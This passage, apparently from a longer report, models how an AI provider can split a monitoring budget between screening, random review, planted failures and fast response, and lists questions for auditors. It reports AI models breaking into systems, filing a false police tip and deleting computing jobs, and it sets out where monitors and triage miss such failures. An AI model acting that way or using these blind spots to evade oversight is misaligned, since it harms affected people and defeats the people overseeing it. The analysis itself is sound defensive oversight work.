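Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law also provides for a channel for the public to report such incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

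The deadlines start at different points.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Super Emitter Program (paused) | A certified outsider detects a large release | 15 days to tell EPA |
| Super Emitter Program (paused) | The operator receives EPA's notice | 5 days to start investigating, 15 to report |
| EU methane regulation | The operator detects a leak | 5 days to attempt a repair, generally 30 to complete it |
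| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days to tell the state, less in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours to tell the state |

The reporting deadlines in the AI laws start when a developer discovers an incident, so they can't shorten the time before discovery. Even if both laws had covered the January break-in that Anthropic discovered in August, replacing a 15-day deadline with a 72-hour one would have cut the delay between break-in and report from about 225 days to 213, or 5%. Such deadlines could discourage a developer from looking for incidents, unless the developer must also monitor its models.

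Both laws apply these deadlines only to serious incidents. SB 53's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would almost certainly exclude the Philadelphia tip. Telling a state agency also does not ensure that the people affected find out. A provider therefore needs its own deadline for warning them, including after failures too small for the law to cover.

### When a dollar does more good in response

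Suppose that a fault does h dollars of harm a day and would end by itself after L days, for example when the provider next replaces the model. Monitoring catches a share q of such faults. When it does, detection takes D days and the response another R. On average,

harm prevented per fault = q × h × (L − D − R)

If D + R is longer than L, the response comes too late and prevents nothing. Otherwise, a dollar prevents more harm through faster response than through a higher catch rate if

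q × days of response saved > gain in catch rate × (L − D − R)

For example, suppose the fault costs $100,000 a day, lasts 30 days if nobody acts, and takes four days to detect. The table compares two improvements the provider could buy for the same price.

| Catch rate now | Response time now | Extra harm prevented by adding 10 points to the catch rate | Extra harm prevented by halving the response time |
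|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 days | $60,000 | $800,000 |
| 80% | 2 days | $240,000 | $80,000 |
| 10% | 20 days | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | 2 days | $240,000 | $10,000 |

A provider that takes 20 days to respond gains more from halving that time than from improving detection, even if it catches only 10% of faults. Each fault it catches has already done 24 of its 30 days of harm by the time the response is complete, so catching more faults prevents little. If the response takes two days, each additional fault it catches prevents four times as much harm, and improving detection helps more than responding faster.

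The result depends on what each improvement requires. Halving a 20-day response may take only a rule about who can withdraw a model at the weekend, while halving a two-day response may take staff on call day and night. Outside reports can also reduce D, and a day cut from D prevents as much harm as a day cut from the response.

A provider can respond faster if it doesn't wait for proof. Suppose pausing an agent costs a customer $50 in lost time and would prevent $10,000 of harm if the danger is real. The pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of real danger exceeds 0.5%. EPA's 98% standard makes more sense for a notice that triggers a compulsory investigation and may publicly link a company to a leak. An AI provider could pause an agent on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before closing the customer's account.

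## A worked budget compared with uniform sampling

The imaginary provider can spend its $20,000 a day in two ways. Under the uniform plan, it reviews 1,000 random sessions. Under the tiered plan, it spends $10,000 screening every session, then reviews 409 flagged sessions and 91 random ones. The better plan depends on where the harm comes from, which the provider may not know.

### Three versions of the same total

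In each of the following cases, the expected harm is $1.2 million a day.

- **Rare harm.** Severe failures do most of the damage, as in the running example.
- **Everyday harm.** There are no severe failures, but each minor failure costs $110 instead of $10.
- **Blind spot.** The harm is the same as in the rare-harm case, but the screen never flags a severe failure. However, 1,000 sessions a day contain a near miss that a reviewer would recognise.

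The table assumes that the provider stops all the harm from any failure a reviewer reads. It leaves out the few dollars of harm a day that the tiered plan's random reviews would stop.

| | Rare harm | Everyday harm | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform plan stops, per day | $1.2 million × 1,000/10 million = $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Tiered plan stops, per day | 90% × $1.1 million = $990,000 | 90% × $100,000 = $90,000 | 90% × $100,000 = $90,000 |
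| Sessions a day that reveal the main fault | – | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Uniform plan reads one | – | every day | every 10 days |
| Tiered plan's random share reads one | – | every 11 days | every 110 days |

The tiered plan stops more harm directly in all three cases, but the uniform plan is quicker to reveal faults the screen doesn't flag.

In the everyday-harm case, a fix that prevented half of the minor failures would save $550,000 a day, so finding the fault ten days sooner would save $5.5 million. The tiered plan makes up that amount in 61 days by stopping serious failures, so the uniform plan saves more only if a new fault of this size appears more often than about every two months. If users report the failures, the uniform plan loses this advantage, because complaints would reveal the fault under either plan.

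In the blind-spot case, neither plan catches the severe failures. But if finding the first near miss leads to a fix that ends these failures, the uniform plan prevents one $100 million failure on average by finding it 100 days sooner. Over the same 100 days, the tiered plan stops $9 million of other harm. The uniform plan is therefore better if such blind spots arise more than about once every three years.

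A later test on the Mythos 5 break-in showed a blind spot of this kind. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic hid that reasoning.

Over a year with one such fault to find, the tiered plan does better than the uniform plan by about $361 million in the rare-harm case and $27 million in the everyday-harm case, but worse by about $67 million in the blind-spot case. A provider that can choose only one plan should therefore choose the tiered one, unless it thinks a blind spot is more than five times as likely as the rare-harm case.

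### When review comes too late

The provider cannot stop every failure a reviewer reads. Anthropic reports that each run in its break-ins involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a reviewer who saw the first signs within an hour could have prevented much of the harm. But once the model had submitted the false police tip, a reviewer could only warn the police.

If reviews come so late that they prevent only a tenth of the harm in the failures they find, the tiered plan still prevents $99,000 of harm a day in the rare-harm case, compared with $12 for the uniform plan. Late review matters more in the everyday-harm case, because it reduces the harm prevented each day without reducing the value of finding a fault that the provider can fix. In that case, the tiered plan would prevent only $9,000 of harm a day and would take 611 days instead of 61 to make up for finding the fault later.

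Reviewers may also approve a dangerous action that they see in time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands during a coding task. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

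The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they were approving routine requests rather than investigating flags, so trained reviewers should do better. If the provider's reviewers did equally badly, the tiered plan would prevent about $134,000 of harm a day in the rare-harm case instead of $990,000.

The provider could instead let its screen block actions without waiting for a person. Claude Code's auto mode does this in two stages. A fast filter checks each risky command before it runs, and a slower check uses reasoning to re-examine any command the filter flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the two stages together caught 83% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use.

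If those rates applied to whole sessions, automatic blocking would stop $913,000 of harm a day in the rare-harm case and interrupt about 40,000 harmless sessions. Blocking would be worthwhile if each interruption cost less than about $23, before counting the cost of the checks. A false block in Claude Code usually leads to one retry. However, Anthropic measured the rates per action. If errors were independent, an agent that took 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block.

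### Where the ranking changes

The false-flag rate matters most, because the tiered plan can afford only 500 reviews. If the screen produces more flags than that and the provider chooses among them at random, the tiered plan stops more harm than the uniform plan in the rare-harm case when

r/f > 2 × 1.2/1.1 ≈ 2.2

Here r is the catch rate and f is the false-flag rate. The factor of 2 appears because screening uses half the budget, and 1.2/1.1 because the screen ignores minor failures. With a catch rate of 90%, uniform review stops more harm only if the screen flags more than 41% of harmless sessions.

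At least one test has produced a ratio below 2.2. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode on tasks such as deleting old code branches and cancelling jobs. The system missed 81% of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones, so it was about as likely to block a harmless action as a dangerous one. The classifier never checked 93 of the 253 actions, because auto mode exempts some kinds of action. The test used constructed scenarios, so its rates may not apply to ordinary use.

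The table applies these measured rates to the provider's sessions in the rare-harm case, with all 500 reviews available for flags.

| Screen | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Flags a day | Harm stopped a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 90% | 1 in 25,000 | 409 | $990,000 |
| Running example, more false flags | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,009 | $49,500 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 40,000 | $11,400 |
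| Auto mode, fast filter only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 850,000 | $600 |
| Auto mode in the stress test | 19% | 19.8% | 1.98 million | $53 |
| No screen, 1,000 random reviews | – | – | – | $120 |

The fast filter catches the largest share of failures but would stop far less harm than the full system, because reviewers could read only a tiny fraction of its flags.

The low false-flag rate in the running example is optimistic but possible. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests.

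A second automatic stage can also make a screen that raises many false flags usable. One that Anthropic described in April 2026 removed 95% of the first stage's flags. When the company planted five transcripts from a test exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage brought four of them to researchers' attention. If the imaginary provider had 10,000 false flags and added a stage like this, the harm it stopped would rise from $49,500 a day to about $780,000, before paying for the extra stage. Because the test used only five transcripts, the share of real failures that the stage keeps could plausibly be as low as 28%, but even then the provider would stop about $280,000 of harm a day.

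The catch rate hardly affects which plan stops more harm. In the rare-harm case, with few false flags, the catch rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 before the uniform plan stopped as much harm as the tiered plan. In the everyday-harm case, the tiered plan would need 61 days to make up for its later discovery at a catch rate of 90%, and 110 days at 50%. False flags matter more than the catch rate in this case too. At a false-flag rate of 1 in 1,000, the tiered plan's 409 reviews of flagged sessions would stop only about $3,700 of harm a day, and making up for the delay would take about four years.

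The cost of screening has little effect until the money for reviews runs out. At $0.0019 a session, the provider could afford only 50 reviews, but using them on flags would still prevent about $121,000 of harm a day in the rare-harm case. At $0.002, it could afford no reviews, and the tiered plan would prevent no harm unless the screen could block actions itself. A cheaper screen leaves more money for random reviews. If screening were free, reviewers under the tiered plan would read a minor failure every 1.7 days instead of every 11, which would remove most of the uniform plan's advantage in the everyday-harm case.

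### A budget for all three cases

Nine-tenths of the tiered plan's screening money goes to chats, which contain little of the serious and severe harm. With failures divided among products as in the earlier ranking example, screening all chats and reviewing their flags costs about $16,200 a day and stops $27,000 of harm. That is a reasonable return, but the same money would give more protection against the other two cases. The provider could instead screen every agent and coding session and a random tenth of chats.

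| Use | Cost a day | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | $1,900 | 1.9 million sessions |
| Reviews of flagged sessions | $1,700 | 85 reviews, for about 83 expected flags |
| Random reviews | $10,000 | 400 from all traffic, 100 from privileged agents |
| Directed search | $2,000 | 100 reviews |
| Planted failures | $400 | 300 tests a month, including reviews and new scripts |
| Response | $4,000 | Staff who can pause an agent or withdraw a model at any hour |

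The next table compares this hedged budget with the first two plans.

| | Uniform | Tiered | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm: stopped a day | $120 | $990,000 | $966,000 |
| Everyday harm: stopped a day | $120 | $90,000 | $74,000 |
| Everyday harm: time to read a minor failure | 1 day | 11 days | 2 days |
| Blind spot: stopped a day | $120 | $90,000 | $74,000 |
| Blind spot: time to read a near miss | 10 days | 110 days | 20 days |

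If the rare-harm case is correct, the hedged budget gives up $24,000 a day compared with the tiered plan. If there is a blind spot, the provider finds a near miss 90 days sooner, which could prevent $90 million of harm. If all the near misses came from privileged agents, one in 100 of their sessions would contain a near miss, and the provider would find about one a day.

The directed-search budget covers reviewing the roughly 100 sessions a day in which an agent contacts a system outside its permitted targets. The provider could also use some of this money to rerun a suspicious task, because failures that are extremely rare across all traffic can be common in a well-chosen test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In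 ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets.

Spending on planted failures can also pay off quickly if it leads to repairs. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs to test auto mode. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on Apollo's attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen. A five-point drop in the miss rate on real failures would be worth about $54,000 a day to the imaginary provider in the rare-harm case.

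The first two plans include no money for response, although their results depend on stopping failures in time. In the rare-harm case, the $4,000 is worthwhile if it raises the share of harm the provider stops by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

The hedged budget relies on chats being fairly safe. If half the severe failures happened in chats, it would prevent about $569,000 of harm a day in the rare-harm case, compared with $990,000 for the tiered plan. A provider that isn't confident that chats are fairly safe could run a much cheaper probe on all of them and send only the highest-scoring ones to the full screen. It should also move money back to screening if random reviews or planted failures show that chats are more dangerous than it thought.

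### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should first check what the monitoring covers. After Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, Rep. Casar's office asked which period, models and types of evaluation the company's 141,006 reviewed runs covered. It also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents, and there was in fact a fourth.

1. **Which activity can't the monitoring see?** The auditor should ask for a count of unlogged activity, and for proof that the logs work. While Anthropic's faulty contractor setting was in place, for example, an empty queue was no evidence of safety.

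2. **What is the chance of review for each kind of session?** The answer should state whether it refers to a whole run or a single exchange, and why the riskiest kinds get the share they do.

3. **How many planted failures reach a person, and has anyone tested this since the last change?** A screen can work while triage discards its best flags. In April, Anthropic said that it regularly changed its second-stage filters without measuring how many real cases they lost. Its monitor had flagged two incidents in which a model deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage didn't pass either one to researchers.

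4. **Who checks the flags that reviewers dismiss?** Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. An auditor could reread a random sample of dismissed flags.

5. **What have random reviews found that the screen missed?** If the answer is nothing, the auditor should ask how many reviews there were and what failure rate they can rule out.

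6. **How long did the last few real cases take, from the first harmful action to the response?** An average could hide one case that took months.

7. **Would the allocation change if the worst failure were ten times as costly, or a tenth as costly?** A developer that has never tried this may have designed its monitoring around a guess.

8. **Can outsiders draw their own sample?** In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran separate analyses of about 250,000 conversations each for Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The samples excluded business and API customers, so they could show little about agents that work for companies.
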